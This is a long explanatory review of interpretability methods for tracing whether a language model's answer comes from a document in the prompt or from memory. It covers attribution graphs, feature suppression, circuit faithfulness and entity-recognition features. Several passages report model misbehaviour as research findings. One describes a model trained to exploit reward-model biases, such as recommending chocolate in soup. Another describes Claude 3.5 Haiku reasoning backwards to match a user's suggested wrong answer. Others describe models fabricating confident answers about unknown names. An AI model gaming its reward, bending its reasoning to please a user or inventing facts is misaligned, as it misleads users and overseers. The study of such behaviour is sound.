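Suppose the graph for the note about Michael Jordan and basketball contains two paths. One starts at the word "basketball" in the note, and the other starts at Jordan's name and passes through features for what the model learned about him. The possible results, assuming the controls have no effect, are:

| Change | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
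| Suppress the note's features | Answer changes | The note's path was necessary |
| Suppress the note's features | Answer stays, but features that promote "basketball" weaken | The note contributed, and something else was enough without it |
| Suppress the note's features | No later feature changes | Very little on its own |
| Suppress the Jordan features | Answer changes | Memory was necessary |
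| Suppress both, when neither alone changed the answer | Answer changes | Either path was enough without the other |
| Patch in "tennis" from another note | Answer becomes "tennis" | The path carries the note's sport and can override memory |

The patch has the same weakness as editing the note, since it creates a conflict that was not in the original run. Suppressing one path avoids this, but the other path may compensate.

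The size of this compensation can be measured. Say that "basketball" leads the next most likely answer by 6 logits. Suppressing the note's path reduces the lead to 4, suppressing the memory path reduces it to 3, and suppressing both reduces it to −1, so the answer changes. The separate effects are 2 and 3, and the joint effect is 7. Yavuz defines the interaction between two neurons as the joint effect minus the separate ones, and the same sum works for two paths:

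7 − 2 − 3 = 2

If the effects had added up, the lead would have fallen to 1 and the answer would have stayed the same. The lead fell 2 further, which suggests that each path does more when the other is missing, so the effect of suppressing the note alone understates what the note contributed.

The investigator can try to prevent memory from compensating by holding the memory features at their original values while suppressing the note's features. If the lead now falls by 3 instead of 2, then 3 is the better estimate of the note's contribution when both sources were present. This test requires access to the model's internal features, because deleting the note would still let memory compensate. It works only if the investigator has found all the features through which memory could compensate, but the graph contains only features that were active on the original run and may miss those that become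 active after the suppression.

### A user's suggestion and the cosine of 23423

In the strongest published case of this kind, Lindsey and colleagues combined a graph, suppression and changes to the prompt. The user asked Haiku to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, and said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate such a cosine directly, but it gave 0.8, the value that makes the final answer 4. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which also rounds to 0.8, so the number alone doesn't show how Haiku got it.

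The graph leads back to the user's suggestion. Features for the suggested "4", for "5" and for dividing by 5 together activated features that link 4 divided by 5 to 0.8, and these promoted the digit 8. The features for "5" came from the question and from the model's own words about multiplying by 5. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to a cosine that would produce it.

The researchers then suppressed each group of features, and each time the features after it on the path became less active. Suppressing the features for 0.8 or for the digit 8 made responses beginning with 8 less likely. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 also moved the response away from 0.8.

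When the user's suggestion was also changed, Haiku's written reasoning consistently ended at the newly suggested answer. A comparison problem required the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can work out. The graph for this problem showed the model calculating the square root of 64. Changing the suggestion did not change the result, although the model's written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt along the way.

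Much of the evidence comes from changing the suggestion, which requires no access to the model's features. Together with the square-root problem, this test shows that Haiku follows the suggestion when it can't do the calculation and ignores it when it can. The backwards reasoning can also be partly detected from the model's answers, because a model that reasons backwards from the suggestion should give a cosine of 0.6 if the user suggests 3. The graph and the suppression tests show that the features for the suggestion helped produce 0.8 in the original run, in which the user suggested 4. They also identify the division by 5 as a step inside the model.

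The cosine problem is also easier to test than the basketball note, because Haiku had no stored or calculated answer that could compete with the suggestion. Changing the suggestion was therefore bound to be informative. With the note, the model could have produced "basketball" from memory, and changing the note shows only what the model does when the note conflicts with its memory. The graph and the suppression tests would then have to provide most of the evidence, and the input test could not confirm them.

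Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that they began with a clear guess about the result, which an auditor may not have, and that the graph doesn't show why Haiku attended to the suggestion. In another version of the cosine problem, they found no sign of a calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing, but could not rule out a calculation that the graph didn't show.

### How well graphs predict the effects of a change

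Individual cases can't show how often a graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the replacement model's responses to interventions match the original model's. Across pairs of features, they report a Spearman correlation of 0.72 between the influence shown in the graph and the effect of an intervention. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are the same, so larger influences in the graph usually correspond to larger effects, but the order is often wrong.

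One layer after an intervention, the changes it caused in the real model and the replacement model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This means that about 36% of the squared size of the real change lay in directions that the replacement model did not predict. The errors compound over later layers. This probably makes predictions about recall less reliable than predictions about copying, because a recalled fact tends to pass through more steps before the answer.

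One cause of such errors is that an intervention can activate features that were inactive when the investigator drew the graph. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied this in sparse autoencoders that score every feature and keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones (16 of 32,768 in the main example). If an intervention raises a feature from 17th place to 16th, that feature becomes active and the one it displaces drops to zero. A standard graph predicts neither change, because it includes only the features that were active at the start.

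Li set one feature at a time to zero and looked at the effect on the next layer's features. Across five public pairs of autoencoders on small Pythia models, 74% to 89% of these interventions changed which of the next layer's features were active. In those cases, the features that became active or inactive accounted for most of the change in that layer's features.

The correction adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including those of inactive features, and then selects the highest scores again. Li measured the error relative to the size of the true change, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1. In the main example, the correction cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121.

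But the corrected features predicted the model's output less well. Li used a task in which the model should choose the verb form that agrees with the subject, and measured the average error in the predicted change to the model's preference:

| Prediction | Average error in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |
| Corrected graph | 0.285 |

The features that become active or inactive make the change look larger than it is. In the model, the part of the activity that the autoencoder can't reproduce also changes and cancels the excess, but Li's test kept that part at its original value. A graph can therefore correctly identify which features an intervention activates and still give a wrong prediction of the model's answer.

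These results may not apply directly to the graphs used to trace answers. An autoencoder that keeps every feature with a positive score had an error of only 0.075 without the correction, because its features become active gradually. The transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use a JumpReLU threshold, which makes features switch on abruptly, so the problem could arise there too, but Li did not measure it.

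Running the model again gives the exact result of a single test, so there is little reason to rely on the graph's prediction. In Li's timing for 48 interventions, rerunning the model took 2.93 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, while the corrected graph took 10.3 milliseconds. The graph is still useful for deciding which features to change.

### When the answer does not change

If suppressing the features for Jordan's sport leaves the answer at "basketball", the model may have recalled the sport through another path, so the result doesn't show that it used the note.

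Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B retrieve facts, using 2,000 facts per model and prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". For each fact, they searched for a small set of layers that could process the name well enough for the model to answer "German". In the other layers, they replaced the activity at the name with activity from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, so that those layers could not supply the right fact.

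The first set of layers usually ended early, on average around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. The researchers then searched again, allowing the set to end later, and found a different set that also produced the right answer for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative routes were longer and ended around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the facts, the researchers could join the early part of one route to the later part of the other.

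If an investigator suppresses the Jordan features in the early layers, later layers may therefore recall the sport again. The answer would stay the same, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that it came from the note. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether models use the alternative routes in ordinary runs. But even a backup that operates only when something blocks the main route can hide the effect of an intervention. They also tested only some combinations of layers, so there may be more routes than they found.

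A model can also read the same information redundantly, in more than one layer. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), blocking attention in any one layer did not reproduce the effect of blocking it in four neighbouring layers, which indicates that the model read a name in several layers. For the same reason, a test that suppresses the word "basketball" at a single layer could miss the note's contribution.

The intervention may also come too late. In the experiments with invented words, patching a stated step had no effect by layer 20 of 36, because the model had already read the information it needed. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's results for the original facts give a rough idea of how often a patch at one layer can fail to detect a fact the model used. The model must have used those facts to answer correctly, but in about one case in six, patching them did not produce the predicted answer.

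An unchanged answer is stronger evidence if the same intervention changes the answer on prompts where the source is known. Before testing the basketball note, the investigator can suppress the Jordan features in a prompt that contains no note. If the model still answers "basketball", the suppression doesn't block recall, so an unchanged answer with the note present doesn't show that the model relied on the note. The note about the invented Daven Korrish allows a similar check for reading. Suppressing the features for "tennis" in that note should stop the model from answering "tennis", because it has no other source for the answer.

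### When only a strong change works

The opposite mistake is to increase the strength of the intervention until the answer changes. Suppose the Jordan features contribute 1.5 logits to the answer's lead of 4. Removing them leaves a lead of 2.5, so the answer stays the same. Multiplying them by −2 instead changes them by three times their original activation. If the model responds in proportion, this takes away 4.5 logits and the answer changes. The features did contribute to the answer, but the result doesn't show that the model needed them.

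Published experiments often scale features by large factors. In the Dallas experiments, Lindsey and colleagues set features to negative multiples of their original values. To make Haiku refuse the harmful request at once, they raised a feature to ten times the activation it had later in the same response. Changing answers through name-recognition features required strengths they describe as "quite high", which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. When they replaced the Texas features with those for other places, places that were not US states needed a stronger intervention than California did.

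A strong change can also put the model in a state it would rarely reach on its own. In Li's experiments, reducing a feature by a tenth changed the next layer's selection in 19% to 25% of cases, while multiplying it by four did so in 95% to 99%. A change that large therefore almost always alters more of the computation than the one feature being tested.

Even when a moderate change to the features alters the answer, it doesn't show which source contributed most. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked in one word for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features for the biases contributed only weakly, less than ordinary cooking features did. Yet suppressing the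 bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". Similarly, suppressing a note's features could change an answer that rested mainly on memory, if the note's small contribution had put that answer ahead.

A group of neurons that changes the answer may not be the only one that can. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons on the two-step questions. In all 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, a subset of one to eight neurons was enough to change it. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened more often when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. Saying that "these 12 neurons carry the fact" would have been too strong in most of the 28 cases.

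Results over a range of intervention strengths are more informative than results at only the strength that works best. If removing the note's features changes the answer, and removing an equal number of unrelated features does not, the note's path was probably necessary. A change that appears only when the features are multiplied by −5 supports a much weaker conclusion, especially if unrelated features also change the answer at that strength.

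### Editing the stored fact

The interventions described so far change features that an investigator has already labelled, and a wrong label can spoil the test. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) instead change a fact stored in the model's weights and look for the features that respond. In their main example, they use an editing method called MEMIT to alter the weights of several layers so that the model completes a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location with "Rome" instead of "Paris". They draw an attribution graph for this prompt before and after the edit, using the same transcoder for both.

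Features that disappear after an edit may carry the old fact, and features that appear may carry the new one. But an edit disturbs much more than one fact. Across 500 edits to Google's Gemma 2 2B, 94.4% of the feature nodes in the edited model's graphs counted as having appeared, and 27.2% of those in the original graphs counted as having disappeared. The researchers therefore measured how much features moved on prompts whose facts they had not edited, such as other subjects with the same original answer. They kept only features that moved more than nearly all the features on those prompts, which reduced the share that appeared to 14.0% and the share that disappeared to 3.2%.

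In the Eiffel Tower example, the features that disappeared included one for the Louvre and one for the French Revolution. Those that appeared included features for Roman mythology and ancient Rome. The edit had evidently changed features associated with the two cities, not just the features for their names. However, a few features turned up in a dozen unrelated edits, and two of them were in the layers where MEMIT makes its changes. These recurring features are probably artifacts of the editing method.

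Friedman and Song tested the selected features by changing them in the unedited model. Over 24 facts, they took the top 5% of the features that had appeared and of those that had disappeared, and compared each set with an equal number of features chosen only for their influence in the graph. Without the filter, strengthening the features that had appeared raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the influence ranking. Suppressing the features that had disappeared lowered the old answer's score by 42.4, compared with 41.3. With the filter, suppression lowered the old answer's score by only 24.8, compared with 35.3 for the influence ranking. The changes are large partly because the researchers tried factors of up to eight times the original activation and used the best one for each set. The method is therefore better at finding features that can produce a new answer than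 at finding the ones behind the old answer.

The transcoder used to trace the model also works less well after the edit. The researchers did not train a new one for the edited model, and trying to adapt the existing one did not help. The replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but barely changed on prompts about unedited facts. A lower score means that more of the influence starts at error nodes, so the second graph is least complete for the fact under study.

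In the basketball example, an investigator could change the model's memory of Jordan's sport to tennis and leave the note unchanged. If the model still answers "basketball", the note is enough to produce that answer without support from memory. But the edit makes the note and the memory conflict, just as changing the note does.

Comparing graphs can avoid this problem. The investigator can first use the edit on a prompt without the note to find the features that carry Jordan's sport, then return to the unedited model, restore the note and suppress those features. This way, the sources never give conflicting answers. Friedman and Song did not test prompts with documents, and the most influential features in their prompts were probably used for recall anyway. That may be why ranking features by influence worked so well for finding those behind the old answer. With a note in the prompt, the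 same ranking would mix features for reading with features for recall, and editing the stored fact could help separate them.

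## Checking that another tool or prompt gives the same account

A graph may show a path from the word "basketball" in the note to the answer, and suppressing that path may change the answer as predicted. A different graph could still pass the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a tiny network. Its input is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. To test an explanation, an investigator keeps the nodes it names, sets the others to 0 and checks whether the output still matches. Three explanations pass:

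| Explanation | Output matches with the other nodes at 0 | Predicts the effect of setting A to 1 | Predicts the effect of setting B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | yes | yes | no |
| B alone | yes | no | yes |
| A and B | yes | yes | yes |

Setting A and B to 1 separately, while the input is 0, helps to choose between the explanations. The output becomes 1 both times, and only the explanation with both nodes predicts this. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable.

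The equivalent test for the basketball note is to patch "tennis" into the note's path alone, then into the memory path alone. The unpatched path will still promote "basketball", so the answer may stay the same, and the investigator should look for a rise in the score of "tennis". It was obvious which nodes to set in the tiny network, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that finding the right interventions is an open problem in a large network, where backups may depend on the context.

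### Different circuits for the same behaviour

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this problem in language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In a pure copying task, each model read five random words, a target word and ten distractors, then the same five words again, and had to produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. An automated search then removed connections between attention heads and MLP blocks for as long as the output barely changed, leaving what is called a circuit. The researchers ran three searches for each of the five conditions in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

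These circuits passed the usual tests of a good explanation. In the four larger models, each kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Removing any of the 75 circuits cut accuracy to below half a percent, and all of them did better than 100 random sets of connections of the same size. But the circuits differed from one another, and in the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. Circuits for rare words also tended to be larger, which could suggest that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism.

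To test this, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added connections found in only one. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition they came from and by 73 points on the others, so connections that had seemed specialised helped almost as much elsewhere. Repeating the search with new words from the same band also changed the circuit. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches, yet the circuits worked about equally well on each other's test data. When a model has several usable routes, a search that removes one connection at a time has to keep some and drop others, and small differences in the input can determine which ones it keeps.

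The usual way of scoring circuits hides much of this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from any head or MLP block in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Scored this way, the connections common to all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.99, depending on the model. When only the selected connections were kept, accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62. The gap was smallest in the smallest model, at 0.22, and reached 0.85 in the largest.

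A faithfulness score can also describe a different circuit from the one shown in the diagram. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a study in which circuits of roughly 100 features explained most of a small model's behaviour on a grammar task. The researchers interpreted smaller circuits, which had a faithfulness score of only 0.21.

An auditor might find different features in the graphs for a note about Michael Jordan and a note about a little-known player. Before concluding that the model recalled one answer and read the other, the auditor also has to show that the parts found for one prompt don't do the same job on the other. Similar graphs don't prove a shared source either. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite research in which the same attention head carried different internal signals when the prompt followed a different template.

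Their tests can detect a real difference between reading and recall. The researchers trained small transformers on a task in which the first token told the model whether to copy the answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of these models, removing attention heads impaired only copying, while removing MLPs impaired only recall. Circuits from different searches for the same rule shared 79% of their combined connections, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

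This result supports using transfer between prompts to tell the two sources apart. However, the two rules always gave different answers, so the experiment does not cover overdetermined answers. The researchers studied connections between whole heads and MLP blocks, and did not test whether circuits made of features, like those in attribution graphs, vary as much.

### Explanations of random networks

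*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The paper argues that this problem is similar to one in a 2009 experiment, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

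The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (1 + number of copies)

A small p means a random network would rarely produce such a good result. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tried this on BERT, an older language model, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat the randomised copies significantly only at the middle layers. Much of the information is already in the words and survives random processing. A classifier meant to distinguish answers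 the model read from answers it recalled needs the same comparison, since it might be detecting how the questions are worded.

Other comparisons include resetting the weights of one part of the network, randomly rotating its internal vectors, shuffling the labels and using a partly trained version. Each rules out a different explanation. For the basketball note, a fully random network is a weak comparison because it couldn't answer the question. A version saved early in training, when the model could copy from a prompt but couldn't yet recall Jordan's sport, would be more useful. If the graph for that version also showed a path for recalling his sport, the path would probably be an artefact. But this comparison would need a transcoder that fits the early version, and one trained on the finished model may not.

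The paper calls beating a randomised network "a low bar". That test would not have identified a unique circuit in the copying experiments, where all 75 circuits beat their random baselines. The paper therefore recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence instead of picking one. It also points out that many of the improvements in methods so far are themselves statistical controls, in answer to the objection that better methods will solve the problem without this kind of statistics. Its own experiments used only probes, so they don't show how often an attribution graph of a random network would look convincing.

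### A dictionary that skips steps

Two dictionaries can also give different accounts of the same prompt, partly because cross-layer transcoders can merge several steps into one. The toy model that Lange and colleagues (2026) used to show this, in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, has two MLP layers and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew that the first layer compares the inputs in each pair and the second combines the results.

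A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever using a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final result directly. A per-layer transcoder was just as accurate, but its second-layer features responded to the intermediate results, as in the real model. The cross-layer transcoder's one-step account is wrong, because the model stops working if the second layer can't use the output of the first.

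The training penalty is smaller when an early feature that is already active also writes later results than when new features activate in the later layers to write them. This is because the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating everything a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the concatenated vector has length √9 = 3. Nine separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have a total length of 9.

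Lange and colleagues found signs of this in real language models. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while a similarly trained per-layer transcoder had about the same number in every layer. In graphs of Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the answer came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but they were spread fairly evenly across the layers with a per-layer transcoder.

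In one case, the two dictionaries gave different accounts of whether Gemma 2 2B relied purely on memorisation. The model continues a phrase from the MIT License, a standard software licence, with the word "sell". The per-layer graph showed features for words about selling and for lists of present-tense verbs. Pushing the verb features down changed the answer to "selling". The same change had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up, so these features weren't specific to memorised text. The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation, and the researchers found no equivalent features in it. They acknowledge that the cross-layer account could be correct, since nobody knows the true circuit.

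A reader of a forum post by Lange and colleagues objected that skipped steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. The group replied that two different circuits can behave identically even on new inputs, so correct predictions don't prove that a circuit is faithful. Another reader had tried the fix the group considered most promising, which separately penalises what a feature writes to each layer. It made little difference to how active features were spread across the layers of a Qwen 3 model.

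Skipped steps do limited harm when tracing an answer's source, if the path still starts in the right place. A direct edge from Jordan's name to "basketball" still points to recall, but the investigator can no longer suppress the features for Jordan's sport in between. A per-layer transcoder is a useful but imperfect check. A toy example in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows that a transcoder can compute its outputs differently from even a one-layer model it imitates.

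### Labels that are wrong or too narrow

A graph can have the right connections but the wrong labels. One cause is feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides a concept among several features that are active in different contexts. The twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" had no single "say during" feature in common. Rewording a prompt can therefore change the features in its graph without changing the source of the answer.

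Researchers usually group such features by hand into "supernodes", but automatic grouping also depends on someone's choices. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instructs a language model not to create "say" groups for function words, including prepositions. Under that rule, features that promote "during" would get no "say during" group. The rule makes graphs easier to read, but it could hide part of the path when an answer about a contract depends on "before" or "after".

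Published labels are not always reliable either. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked an attention head that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous token. Over 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. They also found that Claude Opus 4.1, which they used to describe circuits automatically, showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task. A correct label from such a system may therefore have been recalled rather than worked out from the experiments.

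In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) estimates that an experienced person takes about two hours to interpret one graph. His method tests each feature on extra prompts that keep a concept but change its context. Fixed rules then sort the features by whether they represent a concept, represent a relationship or promote a word. The method makes the grouping easier to repeat and shows whether a label holds outside the original prompt, but it can only test concepts that someone chose to include.

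*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both the grouping and the labelling. It calculates how much each token in the prompt contributed to a neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate answer, then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. This should help to separate reading from recall, because two neurons that promote "basketball" would tend to be grouped separately if one got its input from the word in the note and the other from Jordan's name. Labels based only on the text just before a neuron's strongest activity would often miss this difference, because the previous eight tokens became less and less sufficient to explain a neuron's activity beyond the first three layers.

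One language model writes labels for each group, and another uses them to predict the group's inputs or its effects on the answer. A label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. On eight hand-made groups from the Dallas example, automatic labels scored about the same as an expert's for inputs, averaging 0.77 and 0.78 respectively. They scored higher for effects on the answer, averaging 0.81 compared with the expert's 0.65. But the automatic label for the inputs to the "say Austin" group scored only 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the expert's.

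When the method ran on the Dallas question without hand-made groups, it found a group of neurons that it labelled "Dallas Texas". Setting those neurons to zero cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, which supports the label. Arora and colleagues still chose the number of groups by hand. They also scored the labels on the same prompts used to write them and kept the best of 20 attempts, so the scores may overstate how well the labels fit new prompts. Even a good label doesn't restore a step or an attention pattern missing from the graph.

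### Checks to repeat

Before relying on a graph of the basketball answer, an investigator can repeat the analysis in four ways:

- Reword the question and the note several times, and compare where the important paths start instead of counting shared features. Then take the features found with one wording and suppress them while the model answers another.
- Draw the graph with a second dictionary, such as a per-layer transcoder if the first was cross-layer, or with neurons. If both tools hold attention fixed, their agreement says nothing about why the model attended to the note.
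- Repeat each intervention on at least 20 random sets of features, matched for number, layer and strength of activity.
- Write the labels using one set of prompts and score them on another. The new prompts should include other athletes and other sports, so that a feature for any famous athlete can't pass as a feature for Jordan's sport.

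## Unfamiliar names and rare entities

Several of the earlier tests use Daven Korrish, the invented tennis player, because the model has no memory of him. But models process familiar and unfamiliar names differently, and the dictionaries behind attribution graphs cover common things better than rare ones. A result for Korrish may therefore not hold for Michael Jordan, or for the little-known people and companies found in most real documents.

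### How a model recognises a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that distinguish the names a model knows from those it doesn't. They had two Gemma 2 models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers dropped the names in between. They then recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the last token of each name and calculated

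separation = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. For unknown-name features, they reversed the subtraction. They picked the features with the highest minimum score across the four types of name, which ruled out features that worked only for, say, basketball players. The best ones were in the middle layers. One known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and on the film title "12 Angry Men", and an unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

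These features also affected whether the chat version of the model would answer. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but when they strengthened the known-name feature, it made up an answer. The autoencoders came from the base model, before any chat training, so the chat training seems to have used a recognition mechanism that was already there.

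The features also affect attention. Ferrando and colleagues found that the heads that fetch facts about names attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names, and strengthening the known-name feature increased it. An attribution graph holds attention fixed, so it would not show this effect.

### The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

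Lindsey and colleagues found similar features in Haiku and traced how they interact. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of him. When they gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, outside a conversation, it made up the answer "pickleball".

In the graph for the start of the apology, features related to sport promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology and outweighed them. The "can't answer" features got input from features that are generally active in conversations with the assistant, so the "can't answer" features seem to be on by default. They also got input from features for unfamiliar names. The separate tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activated the features for unfamiliar names, so those may also be on by default whenever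 a name appears.

For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated known-entity and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answered "Basketball". On this account, the model declines by default and answers when such features override that default.

The researchers then asked Haiku for a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study. Haiku declined, and none of the known-answer features was active. For Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Haiku apparently recognised Karpathy's name but had no information about his papers.

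Most of the interventions supported this account, but one did not:

| Question about | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Strengthen known-answer and known-entity features | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan | Suppress known-answer features | Haiku sometimes gives a word that suggests uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan | Strengthen unfamiliar-name features | Haiku does not decline |
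| Josh Batson | Strengthen known-answer features | "Can't answer" features weaken and Haiku makes up a paper |
| Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppress known-answer and known-entity features | "Can't answer" features strengthen and Haiku eventually declines |

Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, which suggests that those features are not enough on their own. Jordan's known-entity features may have kept suppressing the "can't answer" features, but the researchers did not establish the reason. The changes that did work needed strengths far above the features' activity on the original prompts.

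The Karpathy case shows that a model can recognise a name without remembering the fact in question. Known-entity features indicate only that the model recognises the name, so their being active when a note is in the prompt is not evidence that the model recalled the answer.

### Recognition at natural strengths

To avoid the distortions that strong interventions can cause, Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested the two main features from the 2024 study in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using values that the features take on ordinary prompts. They paired questions about known and unknown names and copied a feature's value from one question to the other. One of their measures is

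sufficiency = rise in the rate of declining after copying in the unknown name's value / natural difference in that rate between unknown and known names

Suppose the model declines 10% of questions about known names and 60% of questions about unknown ones. If copying in the value raises the rate for known names from 10% to 15%, sufficiency is 5/50, or 0.1.

For both features, copying reproduced only a small fraction of the natural difference. Che and Li made the model decline much more often only when they pushed the unknown-name feature beyond its natural range. They also asked questions that used rare aliases for entities, and the model answered these less accurately than questions that used the common name. Giving the known-entity feature the value it had for the common name did not restore the accuracy. To check the method, they tested a direction that makes the model refuse instructions.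 This direction had an effect at natural values, so the method can detect such effects.

These results are strong evidence that neither feature is the switch that decides whether Gemma answers. The account of Haiku concerns groups of features in a different model, so these results don't refute it, but nobody has shown that Haiku's features pass the same test.

Che and Li tested a broader direction, the average difference in activity between known and unknown names, by copying values along it. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the unknown value into questions about known names had a strong effect, but copying the known value into questions about unknown names had a weak one. Llama may have several signals that a name is unfamiliar, so removing one leaves the others in place. In Gemma, the reverse copy had the stronger effect.

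Other researchers disagree about how far such directions control a model's behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction perfectly separated invented entities from real ones from layer 5 onwards but barely changed whether the model declined to answer. Pushing the model along it led to more fabrication, because a mechanism that copies the name from the prompt dominated the output. However, in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) found a direction in Gemma-4-12B that, when added in different amounts, raised the rate of declining from 24% to 100% for well-known names and lowered it from 73% to 0% for unknown ones. Researchers evidently have to test each model separately to learn whether a familiarity signal affects its answers, preferably at values the signal takes naturally, which Brzezinka's experiment did not do.

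### Names between famous and invented

Jordan and Korrish are extreme cases. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that 99.7% of the entities in one training corpus fall outside the most frequently mentioned group. For most names in a real document, the investigator won't know whether the model has learned a lot, a little or nothing.

Brzezinka studied this range with 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, divided into ten groups by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages, and 240 invented names. In all four model families tested, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could separate real names from invented ones. In the two families with extra training on Polish text, the classifier's scores for real names also followed popularity. The average rank correlation was 0.28 to 0.57, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.11 in the other two families,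 Gemma-4 and Qwen3. The Polish training seems to be the cause, because the correlations in two of the models rose from 0.10 and 0.19 before it to 0.28 and 0.36 afterwards.

Bielik-11B, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, answered correctly 6% of the time for the least popular names and 68% of the time for the most popular. Qwen3-14B was correct only 16% of the time even for the most popular names and gave confident, made-up answers for the rest. A model can therefore usually be wrong about names that another model of similar size usually gets right, so an investigator can't use a name's fame to judge what a model has learned about it.

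A confident answer also doesn't show that the model remembers anything. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that, when asked about little-known people, some models often declined to answer and the rest always produced a confident biography.

### Rare things without a feature

A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training favours the concepts that come up most often. Anthropic measured this effect in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024, using sparse autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Frequently mentioned chemical elements almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

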